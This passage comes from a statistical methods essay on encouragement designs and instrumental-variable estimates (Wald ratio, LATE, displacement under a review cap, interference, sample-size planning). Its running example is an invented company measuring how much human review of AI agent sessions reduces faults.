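Each column has about 50 always-reviewed sessions, with 20 faults among them. Subtracting these from the encouraged sessions that people reviewed leaves 100 compliers with 10 faults, a rate of 10%. Subtracting the never-reviewed sessions from the unencouraged sessions that nobody reviewed leaves 100 compliers with 30 faults, a rate of 30%. The difference is 10% − 30% = −20 percentage points, the same as the Wald ratio.

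This subtraction also provides a check on the assumptions. Suppose the encouraged sessions that people reviewed had only 12 faults in total. The 100 compliers would then have 12 − 20 = −8 faults, which is impossible, so the result must come from either chance or a false assumption. Słoczyński and colleagues recommend formal tests based on this idea, and say that applied researchers have made little use of them. The tests can reject the assumptions but can't confirm them, even with unlimited data. For example, a reminder that made the agents slightly more careful in every session would violate the assumptions but could easily pass the tests.

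A complier share of 20% may be too high. In an experiment that encouraged Americans to vote in a 2006 primary, Imai estimates that 8.3% of the sample were compliers, 31.1% would have voted anyway, and 60.6% wouldn't have voted either way. People who review AI outputs as part of their job may respond to encouragement more readily than voters, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

### If nobody reviews without a reminder

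Suppose the company's software hides unencouraged sessions from the reviewers. Then D(0) is 0 for every session, so there are no always-reviewed sessions or defiers. Every reviewed session must be a complier, and the Wald ratio becomes the average effect of review on the reviewed sessions. Imbens and Angrist describe this as a known special case. The company also doesn't need to argue for monotonicity, and it can list exactly which encouraged sessions the average covers.

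In the invented company, the sessions that were always reviewed before would now get a review only if the coin came up heads. Suppose this raises the fault rate among unencouraged sessions from 12% to 16%, while the rate among encouraged sessions stays at 8%. The effect of encouragement is then −8 points and the first stage is 30 points, so the ratio is about −27 points. The effect is larger than before because the average now includes the most alarming sessions, in which review prevents more faults.

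Getting the clearer answer means accepting more faults. Raising the fault rate from 12% to 16% in 500 sessions adds 20 faults a day, some of them in sessions that a reviewer would have looked at. One of the main attractions of an encouragement design was that reviewers could open anything they found worrying, and a company with dangerous agents would probably want to keep that.

### The same estimate from a regression

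Researchers usually calculate the Wald ratio with two-stage least squares. The first stage is a regression that predicts D from Z. For the invented company, it predicts a 30% chance of review for every encouraged session and 10% for every unencouraged one. The second stage is a regression of Y on those predicted chances. The fault rate falls from 12% to 8% as the predicted chance of review rises from 10% to 30%, so the slope is −0.04 ÷ 0.20 = −0.20. The predicted chances vary only with the coin, so the reviewers' own choices can't bias the slope.

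With one coin and no other variables, the regression and the ratio give the same number. In EGAP's example of 100 made-up people, both give an effect of 50. Statistical software also calculates standard errors that account for both stages, whereas running two ordinary regressions by hand gives the wrong standard errors.

If the company encourages half of its billing sessions but only a tenth of the rest, the analysis has to account for the kind of session. Simply adding it to the regression as an extra variable can give the groups the wrong weights in the average. Słoczyński and colleagues show this with data from Oregon, which held a lottery for the chance to apply for Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. The chance of winning depended on household size. In the full sample of 23,441 people, two common regressions and a direct estimate of the LATE all suggested that insurance led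 to about one extra outpatient visit in six months. Among the 58 people in three-person households, the direct estimate was 4.0 extra visits, while the regressions gave 2.8 and 2.3.

Direct estimation is simple when there are only a few groups. The company would calculate the effect of encouragement and the first stage separately for billing and other sessions, average each across all sessions, and only then divide the average effect by the average first stage.

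### Where the method comes from

Economists call a variable like the coin flip an "instrument". They have used this kind of reasoning since the 1920s, and early work applied it to estimating supply and demand. Imbens traces encouragement designs to the statistician Marvin Zelen, who wrote about them in 1979 and 1990. Holland (1988), in *Causal Inference, Path Analysis and Recursive Structural Equations Models*, used an encouragement design to study what he called "causes causing causes", and analysed it with potential outcomes. In the company's case, the reminder causes the review, which changes the agent's behaviour.

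Researchers could already interpret the Wald ratio if the treatment had the same effect on everyone, or if nobody received it without encouragement, but neither is true of most real nudges. Imbens and Angrist showed that monotonicity is enough to identify the average effect among people whose behaviour the nudge changes. One of their examples is the lottery that set priorities for the US draft during the Vietnam War. Researchers can use it to estimate how military service affected later earnings, but only for men who would have served with a low lottery number and not with a high one.

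In *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993) then restated the argument with the four types: compliers, always-takers, never-takers and defiers. A statistics journal published the paper in 1996, and these terms are now standard. Angrist and Imbens shared half of the 2021 Nobel prize in economics, largely for this work.

### Is an effect on unidentifiable sessions any use?

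The local average treatment effect (LATE) has been criticized. The economist Angus Deaton wrote, "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE," and compared it to letting a light fall where it may and then announcing that whatever it illuminates is what you were looking for. The computer scientist Judea Pearl wondered whether researchers study compliers because they care about them or because the mathematics works for that group.

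Swanson and Hernán (2014) argue in *Think Globally, Act Globally* that doctors can't act on an effect among compliers if they don't know which patients are compliers. The group of compliers also changes with the nudge. If the invented company replaced its reminder with a cash bonus for each encouraged session reviewed, reviewers would open more of the dull ones. The LATE might then be minus 5 points instead of minus 20, and both estimates could be correct.

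Imbens (2009), in *Better LATE Than Nothing*, replied that the LATE was never supposed to be the main quantity of interest. When people can decline a treatment, an experiment can't credibly estimate its average effect on everyone, so researchers must choose between a credible estimate for some people and a less credible one for all of them. He later compared the LATE to the result of a medical trial that had enrolled only men. A researcher who wanted to know about both sexes should still report the result for men and be clear about its limits.

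Swanson and Hernán don't accept the comparison. A doctor can tell which patients are men, and so knows whom the result applies to. To apply it to women as well, a researcher has to assume that the treatment works similarly in both sexes, but researchers often settle for the LATE because they doubt that effects are similar. Imbens concedes that compliers are a slightly worse case than men, because nobody can identify all of them.

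This objection matters less for some of the company's decisions than for others. The company can't use the LATE to write a rule such as "review all sessions of this type", because it doesn't know which sessions the estimate describes. But if it is deciding whether to keep the reminders, it doesn't need to identify the compliers, since the reminders will lead reviewers to them. The effect of encouragement already shows how many faults the reminders prevent. The LATE also gives the number of faults prevented per extra review, which the company can weigh against the cost of a reviewer's time.

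A company can put limits on the average effect across all sessions. It doesn't know what the fault rate would be for never-reviewed sessions with review, or for always-reviewed sessions without it, but each rate must lie between 0% and 100%. With the invented numbers, this puts the average effect between −12 and +68 points. The range is very wide, but it excludes the LATE of −20. This is because most sessions are never-reviewed ones, and their fault rate is only about 3%, which leaves little for review to prevent.

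Imbens does not object to reporting such limits but argues that researchers should also report the LATE. He imagines two drug trials, in both of which the average effect on survival lies between −25 and +25 points. The drug lowers compliers' survival by 12.5 points in one trial and raises it by 12.5 points in the other. Anyone deciding whether to prescribe the drug would want to know which trial they were looking at.

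Swanson and Hernán prefer to narrow the limits with outside knowledge, as they do with data from an experiment on flu-jab reminders. The invented company might assume that review doesn't raise the average fault rate in either the always-reviewed or the never-reviewed sessions. The average effect of review across all sessions would then be between −12 and −4 points. The evidence that feedback can backfire is a reason to be careful with that assumption, but a company that accepts it can conclude that review helps on average, though by much less than 20 points per session.

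## What does the cap do to the estimate?

So far, the invented company has had as many reviewers as it needed. With the cap back in place, its reviewers have time for only 50 of the day's 1,000 sessions. Reminders can then only move reviews from one session to another, not add more, which is called displacement. If a reminder gets someone to review session 312, some other session goes unreviewed.

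Suppose company policy makes 20 of the 50 reviews mandatory, for agents that propose something drastic. Reviewers choose the other 30 sessions themselves. The software reminds them about a random half of all sessions, and they spend 24 of their 30 discretionary reviews on sessions with a reminder and 6 on sessions without one. Assume that 12% of sessions would have a fault without review, and that every review lowers the chance of a fault by 20 percentage points. Averaged over many days, the results look like this:

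| | Encouraged | Unencouraged | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Mandatory reviews | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Discretionary reviews | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Review rate | 6.8% | 3.2% | 5% |
| Faults if nobody reviewed anything | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Faults that review prevents | 6.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Fault rate | 10.64% | 11.36% | 11% |

The first stage is 6.8 − 3.2 = 3.6 points, and the effect of encouragement is 10.64 − 11.36 = −0.72 points. The Wald ratio is −0.72 ÷ 3.6 = −0.20, or −20 points, which is the true effect of a review.

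The ratio is right even though the reminders changed neither the overall review rate nor the overall fault rate. Without them, both halves would have had a review rate of 5% and a fault rate of 11%. The reminders raised the review rate by 1.8 points in the encouraged half and lowered it by 1.8 points in the unencouraged half. As a result, the fault rate fell by 0.36 points in the encouraged half and rose by 0.36 points in the other. Displacement therefore doubles both the gap in fault rates and the gap in review rates (the first stage), which leaves their ratio unchanged.

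With the cap, the effect of encouragement no longer measures how many faults the reminders prevented. A manager who read the −0.72 as faults prevented would conclude that the reminders prevent 3.6 faults a day among the 500 encouraged sessions, but the daily total is 110 faults with or without reminders.

### Reminders can do harm and still look good

The example assumed that every review is equally useful. But reviewers who choose freely probably choose sessions that need a review, and a random reminder sends them to other sessions.

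Without reminders, about 15 of the 30 discretionary reviews would have gone to each half. With reminders the split is 24 to 6, so 9 reviews have moved from the unencouraged half to the encouraged half. Suppose each of the 9 lost reviews would have cut the chance of a fault by 30 percentage points, while each of the 9 that replaced them cuts it by only 10. Compared with having no reminders, the encouraged half then has 0.9 fewer faults a day and the unencouraged half has 2.7 more, so the reminders cause a net 1.8 extra faults a day.

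The experiment's results don't change. The gap between the halves is still 3.6 faults per 500 sessions, or −0.72 points, the first stage is still 3.6 points, and the ratio is still −20. From these numbers, the company can't tell whether its reminders are harmless or harmful. It would need to compare days with reminders to days without them, preferably assigned at random.

### Why the ratio still works

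The standard proof assumes that a reminder about one session never affects another session's review or outcome. The cap breaks the assumption about reviews. The assumption about outcomes is enough on its own, though the ratio then estimates something slightly different.

Let z_i be session i's value of Z, and let z_−i be the list of values for all other sessions in the pool. Whether session i gets a review can depend on both, so we write it as D_i(z_i, z_−i). For example, an odd-looking session might get a review if it has a reminder and few others do, but not if reviewers are already busy with better candidates.

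We need three conditions:

- The software flips an independent coin for each session, with the same chance of heads every time.
- A session's own reminder never makes its own review less likely. For any z_−i, D_i(1, z_−i) is at least as large as D_i(0, z_−i).
- A session's outcome depends only on whether that session gets a review.

The third condition includes the exclusion restriction. If we write τ_i for the effect of review on session i, Y_i(1) − Y_i(0), the session's observed outcome is

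Y_i = Y_i(0) + D_i(Z_i, Z_−i) × τ_i

Now hold everyone else's reminders fixed in some pattern. Given that pattern, session i's own reminder either gets it a review it wouldn't otherwise have had, or makes no difference. In other words, the session is a complier for some patterns and not for others. Let c_i be the chance, over all the other coin flips, that it is a complier. Because the coins are independent, a session faces the same mix of patterns whether its own coin comes up heads or tails. We can therefore subtract one average from the other:

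E[D_i | Z_i = 1] − E[D_i | Z_i = 0] = c_i

E[Y_i | Z_i = 1] − E[Y_i | Z_i = 0] = c_i × τ_i

Averaging each line over all the sessions gives the first stage and the effect of encouragement. Dividing the second by the first gives

Wald ratio = (sum of c_i × τ_i) ÷ (sum of c_i)

This is an average of the effects of review on individual sessions, weighted by each session's chance of being a complier. Without a cap, c_i is either 0 or 1 and the formula reduces to the LATE.

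In the example of the harmful reminders, the 30 sessions that reviewers would have picked for themselves always get a review if they have a reminder. Suppose 6 in 15 still get a review without a reminder. Each of the 30 then has a 60% chance of being a complier, which gives 18 compliers on average. The other 950 non-mandatory sessions get a review about 1.9% of the time with a reminder and never without one, which gives about 18 more. The two groups therefore have equal weight, and their effects of −30 and −10 average to −20.

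### The weights depend on the cap

The weights come from competition for reviews, so they change whenever the competition does. For example, suppose a company runs three sessions a day, always of the same kinds, and one reviewer has time to look at only one of them. Session A worries the reviewer most, then B, then C. The reviewer opens the most worrying session that has a reminder, or A if none has one. Review lowers the chance of a fault by 60 percentage points in A and 30 in B, and has no effect in C.

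Suppose each session has a 50% chance of a reminder. With a reminder, A always gets the review. Without one, A gets the review only if B and C have no reminders either, which happens a quarter of the time. A's chance of being a complier is therefore 100% − 25% = 75%. The same reasoning gives the rest of the table. In the last row, the reviewer has time for two sessions and opens those with reminders first, starting with the most worrying, then the most worrying of the rest.

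| Cap and chance of a reminder | A's chance of being a complier | B's chance | C's chance | Wald ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review, 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% | −40 points |
| One review, 10% | 19% | 90% | 81% | −20 points |
| Two reviews, 50% | 25% | 50% | 75% | −20 points |

In the last row, A usually gets a review with or without a reminder, so the experiment provides little information about A. Doubling the number of reviews halves the estimate, although review is just as effective in every session as before. Changing the chance of a reminder has a similar effect, so the number of outputs encouraged affects what the experiment estimates as well as how precisely it does so.

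This makes estimates hard to compare. If one company measures an effect of −40 points and another −20, the second company may have worse reviewers, or it may have more of them. A company should report its cap and the share of sessions it encouraged alongside the ratio. Even then, nobody can work out the weights from the logs, because each session happens under only one pattern of reminders.

### When one review affects several outputs

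The third condition, that a session's outcome depends only on its own review, is the most likely to fail badly. The invented company avoids the worst failures because each session has one output, but many agents produce several outputs per session.

Suppose an agent writes two files in each session, and the company grades both at the end. A reviewer has time to check only one, and opens whichever has a reminder. Review lowers the chance of a fault in that file by 20 percentage points. The correction also stays in the conversation, where the agent can apply it to the other file, which lowers the chance of a fault there by 15 points. Each review therefore prevents 0.35 faults on average.

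A reminder about the first file moves the review from the second file to the first. The first file gains the 20-point benefit of its own review but loses the 15-point benefit of the other file's review. Its chance of a fault falls by only 5 points, so the Wald ratio is minus 5, and the company would conclude that review hardly works.

More generally, when a cap forces each extra review to come from another output,

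Wald ratio = effect of an output's own review − effect on it of the review it displaced

In a pool of 1,000 unrelated sessions, the displaced review usually comes from a different session, so the second term is close to zero. The term is largest when the competing outputs share a conversation, a codebase or a memory. The company can avoid much of the problem by letting only one output per session compete for a review.

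Owusu and Avila Márquez (2026), in *Causal Identification under Interference*, show that when anyone's treatment can affect anyone else's outcome, standard estimates recover an average direct effect plus a bias. The average direct effect is the effect of someone's own treatment, given whatever treatments other people happen to receive. Each term in the bias multiplies how much other people's treatments matter by how differently those people were assigned in the two groups being compared, so the bias is zero if either factor is zero.

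A simulation based on data about temporary-agency work in Tuscany illustrates this. People who take agency jobs compete with everyone else for permanent ones, so interference is likely. In the simulation, an agency job raises a worker's own chance of later having a permanent contract by 18 percentage points. When similar workers took agency jobs independently of one another, the estimate had no bias, despite the competition. When whole postcodes took them together, the bias was 1.2 points. Under a strong regional shock, which pushed many people into agency work at once, the bias was 15.8 points, nearly as large as the effect.

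The simulation has no random nudge, but Owusu and Avila Márquez's general result covers designs that have one. For those designs, their proof assumes that each person's take-up depends only on their own nudge. A cap rules that out, so the proof doesn't cover the company's design. The result also requires the nudges, though not the treatments, to be independent. The company can meet that requirement because its coin flips can be independent even though reviews under a cap can't be.

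The two-file example falls in the gap between their result and the weighted average. Assuming independent coins:

| | A reminder affects only its own output's review | The cap makes outputs compete for reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes depend only on the output's own review | LATE | Weighted average of the effects on each output |
| Outcomes also depend on other outputs' reviews | Average direct effect among compliers | Own effect minus the effect of the displaced review |

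The bottom-right cell is the only one in which the ratio can fail to show a large benefit from an output's own review. The ratio could even have the wrong sign there, making review appear to cause faults, if a correction to one file helped the other file more than the one corrected. This might happen if the agent had not yet started on the other file.

### Peers as rivals

Economists have developed methods for experiments in which both kinds of interference occur, but most of the examples involve people who encourage each other. In one example from Nibbering and Oosterveen (2025), *Policy-relevant causal effect estimation using instrumental variables with interference*, encouraging one person to get vaccinated may also persuade a friend, and each person's vaccination may protect the other. They separately bound the direct effect of someone's own treatment, with the peer's treatment held fixed,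 and the spillover from the peer's treatment. For two files in one session, these would be the quantities the company wants.

Their method assumes that encouraging a person's peers never makes that person *less* likely to take the treatment. For one person with one peer, this means

D_i(z_i, 1) ≥ D_i(z_i, 0)

Under a cap, the inequality points the other way. A reminder about another output can take a review from this one but can't give it one. Consider two outputs, A and B, and a reviewer with time for one, who prefers A unless only B has a reminder:

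| Which outputs have a reminder | Which output gets the review |
|---|---|
| Neither | A |
| A only | A |
| B only | B |
| Both | A |

If A has no reminder, encouraging B takes A's review away. B gets a review only when it is encouraged alone. Nibbering and Oosterveen list six types of person who satisfy their assumptions, and neither A nor B fits any of them. B is closest to the "group complier", who takes the treatment only if both people are encouraged, but B does the opposite, because it loses its review when A is encouraged too.

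Their framework does allow for crowding out, but in outcomes rather than take-up. For example, a training programme might help its trainees get jobs at other people's expense, changing who is employed but not how many people are. Under a cap, the crowding out happens earlier, in who gets the treatment, and the limits they derive don't apply.

They also assume that if encouragement doesn't change someone's own treatment, it doesn't change the peer's treatment either. This fits a cap rather well, because a reminder that reviewers in the company ignore usually takes nothing away from other sessions. The assumption could still fail if dismissing reminders takes time. A reviewer who spends a minute considering each of 50 reminders before dismissing them has nearly an hour less to review other sessions.

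*Sharp bounds for within-household encouragement designs with interference* (Acerenza, Martinez-Iriarte and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption about direction. It treats take-up as a game, in which each person's decision can depend on everyone's offers and on what the others decide. Its example is an experiment in Kenya that offered free bank accounts to husbands, wives, both or neither. About 69% of the men and 65% of the women who received an offer opened an account, and nobody without an offer did. The method allows for the possibility that a husband is less inclined to open an account if his wife has one.

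The drawback is that the method gives a range for each effect instead of a single number. It also suits households much better than the company's pool, because it has to allow for how each output might respond to every possible pattern of reminders. Two outputs have four possible patterns, and ten have 1,024. The method could be useful for sessions with two or three outputs, where a company can't avoid interference and is willing to accept a range.

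### Nudging whole sessions

Flipping one coin per session and encouraging all of its outputs together prevents reminders from moving a review between two files in the same session, but the usual calculation then gives a different wrong answer.

With the same two files, suppose reviewers check one file in each session they open. Each review lowers the reviewed file's chance of a fault by 20 points and the other file's by 15. An analyst who treats files as the units counts both improvements in the effect of encouragement but only one review in the first stage. The Wald ratio is therefore −20 − 15 = −35, although the effect on the reviewed file is only −20.

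Kang and Keele (2018), in *Spillover Effects in Cluster Randomized Trials with Noncompliance*, prove that this is a general problem. They apply their results to a deworming programme in Kenya that assigned whole schools to treatment. Some pupils in the treated schools didn't take the pills but could still benefit, because their classmates were spreading fewer worms. The usual ratio therefore doesn't give the effect of the pills on the pupils who took them because of the programme. No analysis of data from this kind of trial can separate the direct effects from the spillovers without bias, but researchers can put limits on some of these effects if they assume the treatment does no harm.

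For the company, −35 may be a good estimate of a different effect, the number of faults a review prevents in the whole session, which is 0.35. The company can estimate that more honestly by treating the session as the unit and counting faults in both files as one outcome. It can't measure how much a correction improves the particular file it was about by nudging whole sessions.

### Drawing exactly 500

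The company's software might pick exactly 500 of each day's 1,000 sessions to encourage, instead of flipping a coin for each one. The assignments are then no longer independent, because an encouraged session competes for review with 499 other encouraged sessions, while an unencouraged session competes with 500.

The dependence between units hardly matters in a large pool. Owusu and Avila Márquez give its size for any two units as −1/(N − 1), where N is the size of the pool. In a pool of 1,000 sessions, the chance that a session has a reminder is 0.1 percentage points lower if another given session has one than if it doesn't. The difference is 11 points if the pool is one team's 10 outputs for the day and the software gives exactly 5 of them a reminder. In that pool, 4 of the other 9 outputs have a reminder if this one does, and 5 of the 9 if it doesn't.

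Even in a small pool, the ratio remains a sensible average if each output's outcome depends only on its own review. Compared with an unencouraged output, an encouraged one has its own reminder and competes with one fewer encouraged output. Under a cap, neither difference can make it lose a review, so the weights in the average shift a little but none becomes negative. The dependence between reviews is a bigger problem when outputs also affect one another's outcomes, because it then adds to the bias.

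An analyst checking for this kind of bias should choose the measure of dependence carefully. One measure that Owusu and Avila Márquez use compares the full list of other people's assignments between the two groups. When the count is fixed, this measure equals 1, its maximum, however large the pool is, because the other assignments always determine the last one, as 999 do in a pool of 1,000. Owusu and Avila Márquez therefore provide other measures that reflect how little the dependence between any two assignments matters, but these require further assumptions about the interference.

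Assigning reminders by a coin flip for each session avoids this issue. The only drawback is that the number of reminders varies. With 1,000 sessions a day and a 50% chance of a reminder in each, it will be between about 470 and 530 on most days.

### Hurried reviews

The company's cap is a limit on reviewers' time. They can review fifty sessions at their normal pace, and more if they read faster. A reminder can therefore affect other sessions by making their reviews worse, even if those sessions all still get reviewed.

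Suppose the reminders get reviewers to squeeze in 20 extra reviews a day with no extra hours. They now review 45 encouraged sessions (9%) and 25 unencouraged ones (5%), so the first stage is 4 points. A normal review lowers the chance of a fault by 20 points and a hurried one by 12. The ratio depends on which reviews the reviewers hurry:

| Which reviews are hurried | Faults prevented, encouraged | Faults prevented, unencouraged | Wald ratio |
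|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 5.4 | 3.0 | −12 points |
| Only those of encouraged sessions | 5.4 | 5.0 | −2 points |
| Only those of unencouraged sessions | 9.0 | 3.0 | −30 points |

In the first row, the estimate is correct for hurried reviews, but the company's reviews weren't hurried before the reminders. The company used to prevent 10 faults a day with 50 normal reviews and now prevents 8.4 with 70 hurried ones. The reminders left it worse off, even though the first stage looks strong because reviewers responded to them.

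The other two rows are worse, because every review prevents between 12 and 20 points of faults and the estimates fall outside that range. Both situations could easily arise, the first if reviewers treat the reminders as a chore and click through them quickly, and the second if they concentrate on the sessions with reminders and rush the rest. The calculation wrongly treats D as the same thing in both groups. The exclusion restriction fails because the reminders now affect how well people review as well as whether they do.

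A strict definition of a review would rule out the laziest ones, but people can still read a whole output quickly or slowly, so the company should log how long each review takes and whether it leads to a correction. If the two groups differ on either measure, the ratio is suspect. If they match but both have changed from their levels before the experiment, the estimate describes review under pressure, which may still be useful if the pressure will continue.

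### Late reviews, and pools that are too big

A busy reviewer may also respond late. This matters for agents in particular, because an agent that doesn't wait for a review will have continued working. Nanda and colleagues noticed in the Meta experiment that late corrections sometimes reached agents that had already recovered. The log would still record a review in these cases, even though there was nothing left to fix.

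*Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (2024) studies this problem in trials where participants rely on a service with limited staff. Participants might all be promised the same help, but the amount they get, which the paper calls the "operational dosage", depends on how many other people are asking for it. Two trials of the same service can therefore find different effects because one was busier.

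A cap can also make a larger sample worse, contrary to the usual advice that more participants are always better. In a simulation calibrated to a tuberculosis trial in Kenya, statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) was highest at intermediate sample sizes. While staff have time to spare, adding participants reduces noise without diluting the service. Once staff are fully occupied, each new participant dilutes the service for the others, and past some point the shrinking effect outweighs the extra precision.

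The company would have the same problem even if every review were prompt and careful. Suppose it expands the pool from 1,000 sessions a day to 4,000 but keeps its 50 reviews and the same split between encouraged and unencouraged sessions. The first stage falls from 3.6 points to 0.9, and the effect of encouragement shrinks from −0.72 points to −0.18. Quadrupling the sessions only halves the random noise in the comparison, so an effect a quarter of the size is twice as hard to detect. Running the experiment for four days at 1,000 sessions a day would also give the company 4,000 sessions, but with 200 reviews instead of 50. The effect of encouragement would stay at −0.72 points while the noise halved.

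## How many outputs should be encouraged, and how large must the experiment be?

The invented company can choose how many sessions to encourage. Under a tight cap, encouraging half of them can be a very poor choice, because most of the reminders ask for reviews that nobody has time to do. A 50:50 split would give the most precise comparison if every encouraged session got a review and no others did.

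To keep the algebra simple, suppose reviewers look only at encouraged outputs. Three quantities then matter:

- κ (kappa) is the discretionary cap: the number of reviews that reviewers can allocate as they like, as a share of all outputs.
- p is the share of outputs that the software encourages.
- c is the share of encouraged outputs that reviewers would look at if they had unlimited time.

In a pool of N outputs, reviewers want to look at c × pN of them but have time for κN. The share of encouraged outputs that get a review is therefore c or κ/p, whichever is smaller. This is also the first stage, since unencouraged outputs get no reviews:

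first stage = min(c, κ/p)

Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, give the standard variance of the Wald ratio when the treatment has the same effect on everyone. For a coin flip, it becomes

variance ≈ σ² ÷ [N × p(1 − p) × (first stage)²]

Here σ² is the variance of the outcome after subtracting the effect of review. For a fault rate of about 10%, it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The term p(1 − p) is largest at p = 50%, which is why experimenters often split samples in half. But the first stage, which enters the formula squared, also depends on p.

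### The best share to encourage

If the company sends few reminders, the cap doesn't bind and the first stage is c. The variance is then σ² ÷ [N p(1 − p) c²], which falls as p rises towards one half. If it sends many, the first stage is κ/p, and substituting this gives

variance ≈ σ² × p ÷ [N (1 − p) κ²]

This rises with p. The variance is therefore lowest where one formula takes over from the other, at

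p = κ/c

as long as this is no more than one half. At that point, reviewers have just enough time for every reminder they would follow, and the variance is σ² ÷ [N κ(c − κ)]. If κ/c is more than one half, the company should encourage half the outputs, and the cap doesn't bind.

Once the encouraged share exceeds κ/c, extra reminders produce no extra reviews. They add unreviewed outputs to the encouraged group, which makes its fault rate more like that of the unencouraged group. Suppose κ is 5% and c is 50%, so the best share is 10%. If the company encourages 50% instead, the first stage falls by a factor of five, from 50 percentage points to 10, while the noise in the comparison of fault rates falls by only 40%. The standard error of the ratio therefore triples, and the company needs nine times as many outputs for the same precision.

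### How many outputs does the company need?

Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect of review, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The true effect then has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 for the test and 0.84 for the power. At the best share, κ(c − κ) = 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225, so the variance is 0.09 ÷ 0.0225N = 4/N. The required sample is

N = 2.8² × 4 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 12,500

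The same calculation for other shares gives the table below, with 1,000 sessions a day and all 50 reviews discretionary.

| Share encouraged | Share of those that get a review | Outputs needed | Reviews used | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 23,800 | 590 | 24 |
| 10% | 50% | 12,500 | 630 | 13 |
| 20% | 25% | 28,300 | 1,410 | 28 |
| 50% | 10% | 113,000 | 5,650 | 113 |
| Reviews assigned directly at random | 100% | 5,900 | 300 | 6 |

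Encouraging half the sessions takes nearly four months instead of two weeks and uses nine times as many reviews. In the last row, the company picks 5% of sessions at random and reviewers look at all of them. This needs less than half as many outputs as the best encouragement design.

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If review lowered the fault rate by 20 percentage points, as in the earlier examples, the best design would need about 800 outputs, less than a day's work. But with only 40 reviews, the formula would give only a rough estimate.

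The formula also ignores variation between days. With a 10% chance of a reminder for each session, reviewers would want to do more than 50 reviews on some days and fewer on others, and they can't carry unused time over. They would average about 47 reviews a day, which raises the requirement from 12,500 outputs to about 14,000. Lowering the chance to 8% would raise it slightly further, to about 15,500, but reviewers would run out of time on only one day in 20. That would nearly eliminate displacement, so 8% is probably the better choice.

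### What if reviewers also choose their own sessions?

If reviewers can open any session that worries them, rather than only encouraged ones as assumed, the experiment can become impractically large. In the displacement example, reviewers could open anything, and they reviewed 6.8% of sessions with a reminder and 3.2% of those without. With that first stage of 3.6 points, detecting a 5-point effect would take about 870,000 sessions, or more than two years of data. Detecting a 20-point effect would still take about 55 days.

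If 20 of the day's 50 reviews are mandatory, the company should remove those sessions before randomizing. They get reviewed whether or not they are encouraged, so including them adds noise to the comparison and no information. That leaves 980 sessions and 30 reviews, so κ is 3.1% and the best share to encourage is 6.1%. The experiment then needs about 19,700 sessions, which takes 20 days instead of 13.

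The company needs a fixed rule for which reviews are mandatory, such as "any proposal to delete a database", which the software applies before assigning reminders. If reviewers decide this afterwards, a reminder could influence their decision, and dropping the sessions with mandatory reviews could then bring selection bias back.

### Reminders that people ignore

Reviewers who see too many reminders may start to ignore them, which lowers c. There seems to be no published measurement of how quickly this happens with reviewers of AI outputs, but the formula gives the effect on the number of outputs needed. If c fell from 50% to 20%, the best share would rise to 25% and the company would need 37,700 outputs, three times as many as before. Reviewers would still do about 50 reviews a day, but the comparison would be less precise because those reviews would be spread across 250 encouraged sessions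 rather than 100.

If the company didn't notice the change and kept encouraging 10% of sessions, it would need 78,500 outputs. A short pilot can help it choose p, and the pilot only has to count reviews, so the company doesn't need to wait for outcomes. The pilot should send few enough reminders that the cap doesn't bind, because otherwise it will measure κ/p instead of c. A pilot of a few days would miss reviewers who lose patience in the third week, so the company should keep tracking c during the experiment.

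### One coin per session or one per reviewer?

Reviewers differ in skill, and some handle riskier sessions than others. If the software flips a coin for each session to decide whether to encourage review, every reviewer has both encouraged and unencouraged sessions, so these differences largely cancel out. The estimate still describes these particular reviewers, and adding more sessions can't make three people representative of a whole profession.

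The company might prefer to nudge people, for example by sending a message each morning to a random half of its reviewers. All of a reviewer's sessions for the day then share one coin flip, and they probably resemble one another. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of sessions that share a coin flip and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between those groups. With 100 sessions per group and an ICC of only 0.02, the multiplier is 2.98, so the sample nearly triples.

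Nudging people relaxes one assumption. For encouragement of whole groups, *Bridging preference-based instrumental variable studies and cluster-randomized encouragement experiments* (2020) requires only that stronger encouragement never lowers a group's average treatment rate. A morning message could lead a reviewer to skip a session they would otherwise have opened, as long as they did no fewer reviews overall. This weaker assumption is unlikely to justify tripling the sample.

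### How rough is the formula?

Researchers often plan this kind of experiment by scaling an ordinary sample-size calculation by the first stage, as above. Bansak (2016), in *A Generalized Approach to Power Analysis for Local Average Treatment Effects*, warns that this can be badly wrong. The scaled calculation gives the right power for the Wald ratio only if never-reviewed outputs have the same average outcome as compliers without review, always-reviewed outputs have the same average as compliers with review, and all the groups have the same variance. The invented company violates the first condition because, in the example without a cap, the fault rate was about 3% in never-reviewed sessions and 30% in compliers without review.

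In one of Bansak's simulations, 30% of the subjects were compliers. A test of the effect of encouragement had 77% power, but the usual test of the Wald ratio had only 61% on the same data. The ratio's denominator is also an estimate, and its errors are correlated with those in the numerator.

Bansak solves this by calculating limits on the required sample size that hold whatever the differences between groups. The only inputs are the first stage, the desired power and significance level, and the effect size in standard deviations. For the company's design with half the sessions encouraged, the limits are about 95,000 and 133,000 outputs, compared with 113,000 from the simple formula. The simple formula's error is therefore much smaller than the increase in sample size from choosing the wrong p.

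The company can also reduce σ², and so make the estimate more precise, by adjusting for information recorded before the coin flip that predicts the outcome. *Design-Based Estimation and Central Limit Theorems for Local Average Treatment Effects* (Schochet, 2023) shows how. The company can use its risk score for this adjustment even though the score failed to remove selection bias, because the coin flip has already dealt with that bias. Splitting the company's sessions into high and low scores explains about 8% of the variation in faults, so it would reduce the required sample by only about 8%.

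### Weak instruments

Economists call an encouragement a weak instrument if it barely changes who gets the treatment. *A note on the properties of the confidence set* (2025) points out that encouragement doesn't always work, so weak instruments are common. Weak instruments make the Wald ratio erratic and bias it towards the naive comparison of reviewed and unreviewed outputs.

The usual check is the first-stage F-statistic, which for a single coin flip is

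F = (first stage ÷ its standard error)²

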